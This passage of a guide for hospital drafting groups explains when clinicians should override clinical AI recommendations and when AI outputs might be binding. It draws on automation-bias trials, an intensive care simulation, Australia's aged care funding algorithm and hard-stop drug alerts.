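The same calculation works when sensitivity and specificity differ, as they usually do in real tools. The Epic sepsis model described earlier had a sensitivity of 33% and a specificity of 83%, at a prevalence of roughly 7%. Suppose that a clinician who examines the patient is right 80% of the time. If the alert fires and the clinician sees no sepsis, the chance of sepsis is about 3.5%. Acting on the alert would then be worthwhile only if the benefit were more than 27 times the harm. That is plausible for a blood test, but much less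 so for a large volume of intravenous fluid. The hospital should therefore set a separate rule for each action that follows an alert.

### What breaks the model

The assumption most likely to fail is that clinicians and the AI make errors independently. The same patients are difficult for both, and the AI may have learned from records that contain clinicians' mistakes. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) examined simulated cases in which an AI assistant was wrong. Physicians who could not see its suggestions still put one of the same wrong diagnoses first in 38.8% of those cases.

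Shared errors change the calculation. Suppose the clinician in the low-prevalence unit also makes seven of every ten errors that the AI makes. When the AI flags a patient and the clinician disagrees, the chance of illness rises from 20% to 32.5%, which crosses the threshold. It rises because the clinician now repeats most of the AI's false alarms, so healthy patients make up a smaller share of these disagreements. The number of ill patients whom both miss also rises, from 2 to 7 per 1,000, and no override rule will catch them because the AI and the clinician agree.

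The model also leaves out facts that only the clinician has. In Nevada, Adam Hart saw that the patient had a dialysis catheter. The catheter made the fluids more dangerous but did not change p, the chance of sepsis. If the harm of the fluids were three times the benefit, the threshold would be 75%, and even a 69% chance of sepsis would not justify giving them. A clinician who has a fact like this should act on it, however accurate the tool is on average.

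Sometimes the AI has more information than the clinician. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes an AI model that scanned a patient's medical records and correctly linked the patient's heart inflammation to a history of lupus, an autoimmune disease. Before overriding, a clinician should therefore check whether the output points to something in the record that they have not read.

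The clinicians' accuracy is probably the hardest number to get, because hospitals that validate a tool seldom test their staff in the same way. A hospital can't take it from ordinary records once the tool is in use, since clinicians will have seen the AI's output before forming their opinion. The best solution is to run the tool for a while without showing clinicians its output, record their opinions, and count how many patients in each kind of disagreement turn out to be ill. These counts include the effect of shared errors, so the hospital can use them instead of the formula. This method requires a reliable final diagnosis for every patient, including those whom nobody suspected of being ill.

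Even a large silent trial leaves considerable uncertainty. With 1,000 patients in the low-prevalence unit, the hospital would see about 90 disagreements in which the AI flags a patient and the clinician doesn't. If 18 of those patients were ill, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 29%, a range that includes the threshold. Estimates for subgroups are even less certain. If the AI is right for 14 of 20 patients with leukemia, its true accuracy in that group could be anywhere from 48% to 85%.

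The override rule should have a middle band. If the whole plausible range is above the threshold, staff should normally act on the warning unless they have a fact that the tool lacks. If the whole range is below the threshold, a clinician who has examined the patient can override alone. If the range includes the threshold, the clinician should get a second opinion. The group should recalculate the bands when the software or the mix of patients changes.

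Staff also need to see how the AI has performed on cases like the one they are deciding. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang, 2026) draws on an experiment with 272 people that tested five ways of describing an AI's performance. People made better decisions when they saw its performance on similar past cases, and this helped most when the AI was wrong but confident. Stating its overall accuracy, the usual practice, did not improve their decisions. A poster stating that the sepsis tool is "90% accurate" is therefore probably useless, while a note beside the alert with the tool's record on dialysis patients might help.

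### Catching dangerous advice in intensive care

A right to override protects patients only if clinicians notice bad advice. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) tested whether 38 intensive care physicians would notice it in a simulated ward in London. Each physician examined six mannequin patients with sepsis and prescribed fluids and a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. For each patient, they then saw an AI recommendation and could change their prescription. The researchers had invented the recommendations, but told the physicians that the system had done well on past data. Four recommendations were safe and two were unsafe. The first was always safe, to build some trust.

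The unsafe doses were extreme. *Evaluating the Human Safety Net* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, describes each patient. One is a 33-year-old woman with infected, leaking heart valves and fluid building up in her lungs. The safe recommendation for her was 30 ml of fluid an hour and a very small dose of vasopressor, while the unsafe one was 278 ml an hour and more than 20 times as much vasopressor. A companion paper, *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, reports that doctors in a pilot agreed with 93% of the researchers' safe and unsafe ratings.

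The physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The paper's abstract gives 92% for unsafe recommendations, but this also counts physicians who asked for a senior opinion. A senior colleague would most likely have rejected the dose, but the experiment did not include one.

Festor and colleagues asked physicians how far they agreed with the AI's recommendation and, separately, whether they would stop it if a machine were about to give the dose automatically. A physician might prefer 60 ml of fluid an hour to the AI's 80 without thinking that 80 would hurt anyone. A protocol for automatic systems needs the same distinction, because stopping the machine at every disagreement would cause constant interruptions. Under the definitions used here, a physician who disagrees with the 80 ml but lets it run has not overridden the AI.

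Physicians stopped 29% of the safe recommendations, which would matter more where unsafe recommendations are rarer. A third of the recommendations in the experiment were unsafe, far more than any hospital should tolerate. If only 5% were unsafe and physicians stopped the same proportions of safe and unsafe recommendations, they would stop about 42 unsafe and 276 safe ones in every 1,000, so only 13% of these stops would prevent an unsafe dose. Stopping a "safe" dose was not necessarily a mistake, since nobody knows the ideal dose in sepsis and the physicians' own first prescriptions for the same patient varied widely. But frequent stops have drawbacks, and someone has to prescribe the alternative.

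Eye-tracking glasses recorded where physicians looked, but worked for only 19 of the 38. Physicians looked at the AI's screen more often when its recommendation was unsafe, averaging 960 fixations compared with 700. They did not look more often at its explanations, the patient's chart or the monitor. They seem to have noticed that something was wrong without investigating why. So asking staff to recheck the patient's data before they override would change what they do, rather than just document it.

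Colleagues also influenced physicians' decisions. Junior physicians asked for a second opinion in 70% of cases and senior physicians in 28%. Requests rose from 40% before physicians saw a recommendation to 57% after they saw an unsafe one. Each physician had two unsafe cases, and in one of them an experimenter playing the nurse made three scripted attempts to change the physician's mind. In one attempt, the nurse asked whether the AI had not seen thousands more patients than the physician had. In another, the nurse raised the risk of a complaint if the physician went against the AI. Two junior physicians gave in and accepted an unsafe dose they had planned to stop. Two cases are too few to estimate how common this is, but a charge nurse who insists on following the alert has more authority than an experimenter playing a nurse.

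This is good evidence that intensive care physicians with time to think can spot a grossly wrong dose, but much weaker evidence that they can spot ordinary errors. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that their extreme definition of "unsafe" may have inflated the stopping rate, and that the physicians had no time pressure and no other patients to attend to.

### Following wrong advice

Clinicians do much worse when an error is plausible, such as a mammogram rating that is one category too low, than when it is absurd, such as a twentyfold overdose. Sánchez reports that in the mammography experiment described earlier, even moderately experienced radiologists fell from 81.3% correct to 24.8% when the suggestion was wrong.

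Language models raise the same problem, because a fluent paragraph can make a wrong diagnosis sound well reasoned. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* gives the full results of the trial mentioned earlier, run with 44 trained physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Half the physicians got ChatGPT-4o's advice unaltered, and the other half got advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Blinded reviewers scored the physicians' reasoning at 84.9% with unaltered advice and 73.3% with the errors, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. The gap in choosing the right diagnosis was 18 points.

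Both figures are averages over all six cases, including the three without planted errors. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, the drop in those cases was about twice as large. The physicians were free to ignore the advice, but NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% consulted it. Describing the AI as "optional" in a protocol therefore provides little protection.

Cusacovich and colleagues tested a more realistic setting, in which 13 Spanish family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In about half, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses. Physicians included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. When the assistant was wrong, physicians who saw its suggestions put a matching wrong diagnosis first 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for those who did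 not see them. With so few physicians, that difference could be due to chance. Physicians working without the assistant could not look anything up, which probably made it seem more helpful than it would be in a clinic. One of the researchers also works for the company that makes it.

If the difference between physicians who could see the AI and those who could not is real, more than two-thirds of the matching errors would have happened anyway. A reviewer who finds that a clinician followed a wrong recommendation should therefore not assume that it caused the mistake, and an audit of real overrides has to allow for this.

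Warnings can help physicians who use AI advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* randomised 72 physicians trained in AI, who worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained serious errors in three of the cases. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light for each piece of advice, based on combined ratings from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the group that saw the advice alone, though the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

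Because the physicians saw both warnings together, the trial can't show which one worked. Wang's result suggests that it was the traffic light, since a general accuracy figure had no effect in that study. But the traffic light is itself an AI recommendation. If all four models make the same mistake, the light will be green, and a physician will have even less reason to doubt the advice.

Better explanations might also help. The physicians in the intensive care simulation saw brief technical explanations, such as a ranking of the data that influenced the dose. Language models can give reasons in ordinary sentences, and *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* argues that these can help physicians verify a diagnosis. A group choosing how to display explanations should test the display on cases where the AI is wrong, because a persuasive explanation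 of a wrong answer could easily do harm.

### AI alone, clinicians alone and both together

In all of these experiments, researchers planted or selected the AI's errors. They show what happens when the AI is wrong, but a hospital also needs to know how often clinicians would do better to follow it. The best recent systems score far higher than generalist physicians on some diagnostic tests.

In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that coordinates several AI models as if they were a panel of doctors. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, describes the evaluation, which uses 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. A physician or an AI system starts with little information and chooses which questions to ask and which tests to order before committing to a diagnosis. A separate language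 model holds the case file and reveals only what the physician or system requests. This imitates clinical work better than a case summary that already contains all the important facts.

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO was right in 83% of these difficult cases, compared with 36% for physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026), a Korean news report, says the physicians were right in 22% of the difficult cases without references. It also cites TechCrunch's criticism that the physicians were internists and generalists, while hospitals would send such cases to specialists or a team.

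That criticism is fair for the rare diseases, but much less so for the emergency cases, where a generalist often decides. If the AI and the physicians made errors independently, then when only one of them was right, it would be the AI about 90% of the time on the difficult cases and 82% on the emergency ones. A physician who overrode a system like this without having information the system lacked would usually make the diagnosis worse.

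A hospital can't assume these numbers apply to its own software. MAI-DxO and a sepsis alert with a sensitivity of 33% are both "clinical AI", but they justify opposite attitudes to overriding. The drafting group should refuse to discuss whether AI in general is better than doctors and consider only the tool used on its own wards.

Physicians using an AI model can do worse than the model alone, as an early trial found. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave some physicians a language model in addition to their usual resources and others only the usual resources. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the 50 physicians had median scores of 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without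 it. The physicians who had the model must have left much of its ability unused, perhaps because they rejected good advice or asked poor questions. Both the models and physicians' familiarity with them have changed a good deal in the two years since the trial.

*Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, November 2026) found a much larger benefit. Nine primary care physicians wrote management plans for 200 written cases, one physician per case. After submitting each plan, the physician saw a recommendation from Google's Gemini 3 Flash and could revise the plan. The share of plans that followed clinical guidelines rose from 50.5% to 70.0%. The AI's advice led physicians to a better-rated plan in 25.5% of cases and a worse-rated one in 3.0%.

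The physicians seem to have been selective about following the AI. They left their plan unchanged in 22.1% of ordinary clinic cases but only 7.5% of specialist cases, where they knew less and where adherence to guidelines doubled from 30.2% to 60.4%. One physician rightly rejected advice to start a thyroid drug before a confirmatory test. An override protocol should encourage roughly this pattern, with clinicians relying on the AI more outside their own field than within it.

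The physicians may still have overridden the AI too often. On a larger set of 3,200 cases from the same source, Gemini models working alone, without web search, followed the guidelines in 71.6% to 83.1% of cases. Even the weakest model did about as well as the physicians did with AI. This comparison is rough because the two sets of cases are not identical.

The scoring also favours AI. A Gemini model graded the plans against guidelines, and a plan lost more points for leaving out a test than for ordering an unnecessary one. Physicians write short notes and put off low-value tests, while a language model can easily list everything. No comparison group revised their plans without AI, so some of the improvement may come from a second look. Bergamaschi and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, acknowledge these problems and say the study doesn't show whether AI outperforms primary care physicians.

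### From simulated cases to the bedside

Simulations are the best way to find out what wrong advice does to a clinician's judgment. Researchers can plant an error in the AI's advice, knowing the right answer, and show the same patient to people with and without the AI. Doing this in the care of real patients would be unethical. Simulations are also good for comparing designs, such as a screen with and without a traffic light.

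Studies based on written cases are poor at measuring how often clinicians should override AI. In most of them, the clinician and the AI get the same information, because the researchers wrote all of it down. This removes one of the best reasons to override, which is that the clinician has noticed something missing from the record. For example, a clinician might see a patient's dialysis catheter that the record doesn't mention, but in a written case, neither the clinician nor the AI would know about it unless the text included it. Comparisons such as Microsoft's may therefore underestimate how useful a clinician's override can be.

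But simulations may also make clinicians look more careful than they are. A physician in a study has one patient at a time, knows that someone is watching and may expect a trick. Attention probably fades on a ward where the tool has been right for weeks. The physicians who stopped 83% of the unsafe doses would probably do worse at the end of a night shift, facing the tool's first wrong recommendation in a month.

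There is less evidence from real clinics. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which researchers checked whether physicians were copying a chatbot's assessments. A computer classifier could hardly distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who didn't. This suggests that physicians weren't copying the assessments wholesale, but the comparison doesn't isolate the patients for whom the chatbot was wrong.

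An AI system that improves treatment decisions or performs well on past data may still not help patients. Bergamaschi and colleagues cite a large randomised trial in primary care in which an AI system improved the quality of treatment plans but did not significantly reduce the share of patients whose treatment had failed after 14 days. Festor and colleagues cite a kidney injury alert that performed well on past data but made patient outcomes worse when it was used. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that Microsoft's simulation did not establish how the system affects patient outcomes. The company has started a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

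A hospital can run a small simulation of its own in week 8 of the drafting schedule, when staff try the draft protocol on cases. The group should include in the cases several wrong recommendations based on the tool's known failures, such as a sepsis alert that recommends fluids for a patient on dialysis, and some correct ones that look odd. It should not tell staff how many are wrong. Ten cases are too few to measure anyone's accuracy, but if nobody on the night shift notices that the fluids would be dangerous, permission to override won't fix that problem.

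## Deciding whether any output may be binding

The rules discussed so far assume that someone at the bedside can override an AI recommendation. A hospital can take that power away, sometimes by accident, for example by buying software that gives staff no way to decline a recommendation. The drafting group should therefore decide how much authority each output has before writing a clause about overriding it.

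### Four degrees of authority

The degrees differ mainly in what happens when nobody on the ward does anything.

| Degree of authority | If staff do nothing | Example | How it usually goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice that needs acceptance | The patient's care stays the same | An order for fluids waits for a physician's signature | Staff miss a correct recommendation |
| Action unless vetoed | The software acts | A pump starts the fluids after ten minutes unless someone cancels | A wrong action goes ahead because staff were busy |
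| Hard stop with a way round it | The clinician's order does not go ahead | The software blocks a drug order until a pharmacist agrees | Treatment waits while the clinician looks for the pharmacist |
| Binding output | The output stands, and it would stand even if staff objected | Patients get intensive care beds strictly in order of a risk score | An error stands although everyone can see it |

The rows are not a strict ranking, because a hard stop can only block an action, while software that acts unless vetoed can give a patient a drug. One tool can also have several degrees of authority. For example, it might advise on fluids but automatically move patients up the emergency queue.

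An output may be more binding at night than the written rules suggest. If the only person who can override a hard stop is a pharmacist who goes home at six, the block is binding until morning. The group should work out the table for the worst-staffed hour of the week.

### Why a hospital might want a binding output

Fairness between patients is the best reason to make an output binding. If clinicians can override a priority score, a patient with a confident physician or an insistent family will tend to do better than an equally ill patient without them. Moving one patient up the list also moves others down, and the clinician who asks for the change usually knows only the patient it would help. The United States ranks most liver transplant candidates by a score that their own doctors can't change. Those doctors can ask a national review board for an exception, which leaves the decision to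 people without a loyalty to one patient.

Human error is a weaker reason for making an output binding than it looks. Suppose a tool recommends one of two treatments in each of 1,000 cases, and clinicians want to override 100 of the recommendations. They are right in 40 cases and wrong in 60, so they are right slightly more often than the radiologists who disagreed with the AI in the mammography experiment described earlier.

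| Rule for the 100 disagreements | Wrong decisions | Extra reviews |
|---|---|---|
| The clinician decides | 60 | 0 |
| The output is binding | 40 | 0 |
| A second clinician, right 80% of the time, decides | 20 | 100 |

Making the output binding works better here than letting clinicians override it freely. Involving a second clinician works better than either, and would do so at any accuracy above 60% on these 100 cases. A hospital can't assume that accuracy, because these cases are probably harder than average. Still, if a hospital distrusts its clinicians' overrides, a second clinician is a better remedy than forbidding them, provided one is available in time.

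A binding output also has disadvantages not listed in the table. The clinician may know something the software has no field for, such as the dialysis catheter in Nevada. The hospital loses information, because overrides are one of the few regular signs that a tool is failing for some group of patients. And a clinician who carries out a decision they could not change has to explain it to the patient.

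### Australia's aged care algorithm

Australia has tried this nationally in its Support at Home programme, which pays for care that lets older people stay in their own homes. An assessor visits or calls and records the person's health, mobility and circumstances in the Integrated Assessment Tool. One algorithm then assigns the person one of eight levels of ongoing funding, and another sets their priority in the queue.

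The tool is a "rules-based algorithm", as the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* describes it, and not a learning system. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA nitpicks 'AI' v 'algorithm' rather than answer the question* reports that the health department said it was not aware of any AI being used in the assessments. This makes little difference to a drafting group, because the assessor has met the person but can't change the funding level, and a nurse facing a binding sepsis score is in the same position.

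Lauren Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that early official guidance promised assessors an override, but the government removed it before the tool went live in November 2025. Internal papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom of information law show that the removal was partial. Assessors could still override the outcome to recommend short-term care, such as the end-of-life pathway, or a permanent place in a care home. They were told not to use the override to change someone's ongoing home support, for example from level 3 to level 4, which was the decision people were most likely to dispute.

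The department gave consistency as its reason, saying in its talking points that the algorithm allocates funding "consistently to older people based on their clinical needs". It has also pointed out that money for aged care is limited. According to Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care*, the minister for aged care, Sam Rae, defended the reforms by saying that the previous system had allocated A$4 billion incorrectly. If so, the old system needed fixing, but the figure alone doesn't show that assessors' discretion caused the errors, or that the new algorithm makes fewer.

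The evidence behind the algorithm was too weak to support a binding output. The department built it on 22,002 assessments from a three-month pilot that began in April 2023, and hired the consultants Taylor Fry to review the data. Their review mainly considered whether the data could support a classification system that ran alongside funding decisions without determining them. It did not cover whether the system would be good enough to replace a human decision-maker. The consultants also thought it prudent to run such a system for a period with no direct effect on funding.

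They also found that assessors had used two incontinence scales and a depression scale with fewer than 3% of participants, probably because few people met the criteria for them. Assessors had seldom used the cognitive tests in the first half of the pilot, until the department reminded them. These gaps don't show that the algorithm is wrong, but they make its output a poor basis for a binding decision about someone with dementia.

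The tool draws on 11 validated instruments, and Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire* argues that combining them compounds their errors. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out, but a person near the boundary between two funding levels can lose a whole level through one small error. The article's stronger objection is that nobody has studied how well the assessments predict the services people go on to use or what happens to them.

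John Wilson, who was almost 92, received A$58,000 a year at the second-highest level, SBS reports, which was more than his family had expected. But the algorithm gave him a low priority score, and his family was told to expect a ten-month wait. An assessor with an override could have moved him up. Unless the government also paid for more places, someone else, possibly just as frail, would then have waited longer. The case is a good argument for letting someone correct a priority score, but a weaker one for letting each assessor do it alone.

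### What changed after the complaints

The government's first responses left decisions to the algorithm. On 3 June 2026 it announced a priority pathway for people with motor neurone disease, after the tool repeatedly failed to detect how fast they were deteriorating. It also planned to let staff edit completed assessments. The Medical Republic's *IAT 'fix' labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* quotes an expert who criticised this change as inefficient.

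Assessors who are allowed to change the answers but not the result also have a reason to adjust the answers until the result looks right. This may help the client, but it spoils the data needed to find out whether the algorithm works. In an honest override, the assessor leaves the original answers unchanged and records the disagreement.

The Senate went further on 2 July, when it passed a bill to restore the override, according to the Australian Greens' *Labor's failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026). The Greens sponsored the bill with the opposition Coalition and the independent senator David Pocock. Liao reports that it would also require decision notices to explain how the tool was used, and would give people assessed since 1 November 2025 a right to reassessment if they thought the algorithm had made a mistake.

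Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* describes an override that would apply when an assessor believed the tool had underestimated someone's needs or priority. A one-way override like this protects people from too little care, but each use costs money or lengthens someone else's wait. If a hospital adopted the same rule for intensive care beds, most of its patients would soon be near the top of the list.

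The government preferred an escalation route. CareVision's *Government Plans Human Review Pathway for Complex Aged Care Assessments* (2026) says that clinical delegates, the officials who approve assessments, will be able to refer complex cases to the department. Liao says staff can change the algorithm's inputs, but its output on funding is final. The Older Persons Advocacy Network, which represents people who use aged care, called the route sensible but wanted independent advocates involved and a clearer way to appeal.

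In October 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the Ombudsman said the law still gave assessors no authority to replace the system's decisions, so the Senate's bill had not yet taken effect. Public information did not adequately explain how answers led to results. The department had also not complied with two recommendations from the royal commission on Robodebt, an unlawful automated scheme that pursued welfare recipients for debts. One called for routes to review, plain-language explanations and published algorithms, and the other called for a body to audit automated decisions.

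The department replied that it had drawn on the 2023 trials and on more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25. The Ombudsman answered that the trials and consultations involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. The department had published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October, but it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use it to reproduce a result.

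The Ombudsman's findings concern explanation, review and legal authority, and they would hold even if the algorithm turned out to be fairly accurate. The Ombudsman did not test whether the results were clinically correct or estimate how often they were wrong. The Ombudsman recommended a law that would let delegates substitute their own decision when an outcome was clinically inappropriate or against the person's best interests. The department "noted" the recommendation and pointed to its narrower escalation route.

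Yesil (2026) reports in *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* that a Senate committee called for much the same legal change in an interim report. The committee also found that flawed scoring was delaying care and pushing people into hospitals and care homes too early. Public inquiries hear mainly from people who choose to come forward, so this is better evidence that such cases exist than of how many there are. Yesil rightly adds that an override would not repair the scoring itself, which is a reason to record every override.

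The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027. It has also ordered an independent review of both algorithms and says the report will be published in the first half of 2027.

### What the review figures prove

People made 989 requests for review of the tool's decisions between November 2025 and early June 2026, compared with 170 in the whole 2024–25 financial year under the old system. The monthly rate rose roughly tenfold. Liao gives the outcomes of most of the 989 requests.

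| Outcome by early June 2026 | Requests |
|---|---|
| Decision affirmed | 92 |
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 |
| Withdrawn | 215 |
| No legal standing | 102 |
| Finalised, outcome not given | 65 |
| Not yet finalised | 383 |
| Total | 989 |

Reviewers are known to have affirmed or changed 224 decisions, of which they changed 132 (59%). Another 65 cases are unexplained, so the true share could be anywhere from 46% to 68%. Either way, a large share of the people who got a ruling had a good case, but they had to wait for a formal review to prove it because the system had no override at the first stage.

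The figures don't show how often the algorithm is wrong. If assessments continued at the 2024–25 pace of 200,000 a year, about 117,000 people were assessed in those seven months, and fewer than 1% of them asked for a review. Some of the rest were surely content, but others were too ill to complain or didn't know they could. People who received too much funding had no reason to complain, so the reviews can't reveal the overpayments that partly motivated the reform.

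A changed decision does not prove that the algorithm was at fault, since the assessor may have recorded something wrongly. The department has blamed assessors' errors, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*, and the independent MP Monique Ryan replied that it had missed the point. In principle, the two explanations are easy to separate by correcting the recorded answers for each changed decision and running the algorithm again. If the result is now right, the assessor made the mistake. If it is still wrong, the rules are missing something, and only an override or a new rule will help.

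A hospital could learn more than this from far fewer cases. It would need to draw them at random, including from people who never complained, and have clinicians assess each one without seeing the algorithm's result.

### Hard stops on drug orders

Hard stops are the closest thing to a binding output that researchers have tested in a randomised trial. *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) reports a trial of an alert about warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, which can cause serious bleeding when taken together. The trial involved 1,981 clinicians at two hospitals in Philadelphia in 2006 and 2007, and used conventional software with fixed rules.

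The alert made clinicians more likely to give up the order. They did not reorder the drug within ten minutes in 57% of 194 alerts, compared with 14% of 148 in the control group. But the researchers ended the trial early because the block had delayed treatment for four patients, two who needed the antibiotic and two who needed warfarin.

Was that the right decision? If clinicians facing the block had behaved like the control group, they would have given up about 26 orders instead of 111, so the block prevented about 85 risky orders, or 21 for each delay the researchers found. But most patients who take both drugs do not bleed. If one in 50 had a serious bleed, which is an invented figure, the block would have prevented fewer than two bleeds while causing four delays, and an infection that needs this particular antibiotic can also be dangerous.

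An alert that clinicians can override avoids the delays but may bring no benefit. In another trial published in 2010, Strom and colleagues tested an alert about warfarin and anti-inflammatory painkillers that required a response but let clinicians go ahead with the order. Clinicians dropped the order after 25% of these alerts, compared with 28% after the standard commercial alert.

Later work mostly supports hard stops, with the same warning. *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems* (Powers et al., 2018), a review of published studies, found that hard stops often improved care. It also found more frequent alerts, delays to treatment and clinicians avoiding the blocked workflow.

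Hard stops make most sense where nearly every blocked order is a mistake. An order for daily methotrexate tablets for arthritis is a good example, because patients should take the drug once a week and a daily dose can kill. The warfarin alert was a harder case, since some patients needed both drugs. For such a block, the protocol should name someone who can lift it at any hour and set a time limit, perhaps five minutes for an urgent drug, after which the order goes ahead with a warning to the pharmacist. The hospital should also record how long each patient with a blocked order waited. The Philadelphia researchers found the harm because they were running a trial, but an ordinary hospital might not have noticed four delays in six months.

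### AI agents that act before anyone looks

An AI agent carries out a task over several steps without waiting for someone to approve each one. In a hospital, it might detect a falling potassium level, order a repeat test and book the patient's follow-up. Most such actions would fall in the second row of the first table, where the software acts unless someone vetoes the action.

Whether it is safe to let an agent act unless staff veto the action depends a good deal on the cases nobody looks at. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, 5% of them wrong, and staff have time to look at 600 before a deadline. About 380 of the other 400 are right and 20 are wrong. None of the 400 happens if staff must accept each action first, but all of them happen if the agent needs only the absence of a veto. Letting them happen does more good than harm as long as a wrong action is less than 19 times as harmful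 as a right one is beneficial. As with the sepsis alert, a blood test meets that condition more easily than a large dose of fluid.

Staff will also miss some errors among the 600. Even if they stopped 83%, as physicians did in the intensive care simulation, about five of the 30 wrong actions they looked at would still go through.

In October 2026 the American Medical Association published a framework based on the idea that AI agents should earn clinical authority through evidence. A drafting group can apply that idea to each action separately, so that earning authority to order repeat tests does not give an agent authority to change a dose. For each action, the agent first runs silently and then gives advice. If staff can easily reverse the action, the agent can then take it, subject to a veto.

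Good results from an agent that gives advice partly reflect the work of clinicians who rejected its bad advice, and making its output binding would remove that check. Before deciding, the hospital should therefore score the agent's original proposals, including the ones staff changed.

Establishing an agent's safety record takes more cases than people tend to expect. If an agent makes no serious error in 300 actions, its true error rate could still be as high as 1%. To be reasonably confident that the rate is below one in 1,000, the hospital would need about 3,000 actions without a serious error. A software update may make some of that record irrelevant, so the agent should go back to only giving advice until someone has checked the new version.

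### Tests before making an output binding

The group should refuse to make an output binding unless it passes all of these tests.

1. **The decision shares out something scarce.** For one patient's treatment, a second opinion does the same job better in most cases. If there is no time for a second opinion, there is no time to correct a binding error either.
2. **The hospital knows what it would lose.** A silent trial should have shown how often clinicians' overrides would have been right. If they are right more often than wrong, and the two kinds of error are about equally serious, a binding output makes care worse.
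3. **Someone has tested the version in use.** The test should cover the hospital's own patients, without clinicians correcting the output, and compare it with what happened to them.
4. **An outsider can reproduce a result from the recorded answers.** Otherwise patients can't tell whether to appeal, and reviewers can't tell a data error from a bad rule.
5. **A person outside the treating team can change the result in time.** For home care that might mean a week, and for an intensive care bed, minutes. The reviewer must be able to replace the result itself, because a power to re-enter the data is no help when the rules are wrong.
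6. **A named person answers for the output.** It can't be the clinician who had no power to change it.
7. **The authority expires.** After six months, say, the output goes back to being advice unless the approver renews its status on fresh evidence.

The lawyer should also confirm that the law allows the arrangement, since the rules on automated decisions covered earlier may forbid it outright.

Australia's algorithm passes the first test because money and places are limited. According to the Ombudsman's account of the trials, it fails the third, and it will not clearly pass the fifth until the new review route opens. Few hospital tools would do better today. A priority score for scarce beds might eventually pass all seven tests if it had an on-call reviewer from another unit, but a sepsis alert that orders fluids would fail the first.

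## Writing the clauses of the protocol

Few AI outputs should be binding, so the drafting group has to write down how staff can override nearly every tool. The clauses below follow roughly the order in which a clinician would need them. The model wording, time limits and requirements are examples written for this reference. No hospital has tested them, and each hospital's physicians and nurses should set the clinical thresholds.

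### How much to ask of staff

If every override needs a form and a second signature, some staff will follow bad advice to avoid the paperwork. Pan, Liu and Liu (2026), in *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI*, propose grading the checks by how badly the patient could be hurt if the AI is wrong, whether the action is urgent or irreversible, how much uncertainty or conflict there is, and whether bias could distort the recommendation. They also want hospitals to list in advance the groups for whom a tool performs poorly, because a clinician can rarely detect bias from one patient. Their framework is based on earlier research, and nobody has yet shown that it improves care.

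For a short protocol, severity and reversibility are probably enough.

| If the action is wrong | Example | To override | To accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor harm, easy to reverse | Repeating a blood test | No reason | No reason |
| Serious harm or hard to reverse | Giving a large volume of fluid | One reason code | Examine the patient first |
| Serious harm and hard to reverse | Giving chemotherapy | A specific reason and a second clinician | A specific reason and a second clinician |

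The same action can belong in different rows for different patients. A large volume of fluid belongs in the bottom row for a dialysis patient, whose kidneys can't clear the surplus as most people's can.

The group also has to grade how easily the clinician's alternative could be reversed if it proved wrong. If a nurse wrongly declines to give a treatment that an AI recommends, the patient goes without it for a while, but staff can usually start it later. When a physician wrongly orders a drug despite an AI's warning, the patient may have already received it by the time anyone notices the mistake. An override that adds a risky treatment therefore needs a check beforehand, while one that withholds a treatment needs a deadline for reassessment. In septic shock that deadline has to be short, because the harm from delayed treatment is also hard to reverse.

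The protocol should make some advice against acting easier to override. For example, if a physician admits a patient against a tool's advice and turns out to be wrong, the only harm may be an unnecessary night in hospital, so that override should be easy unless beds are scarce.

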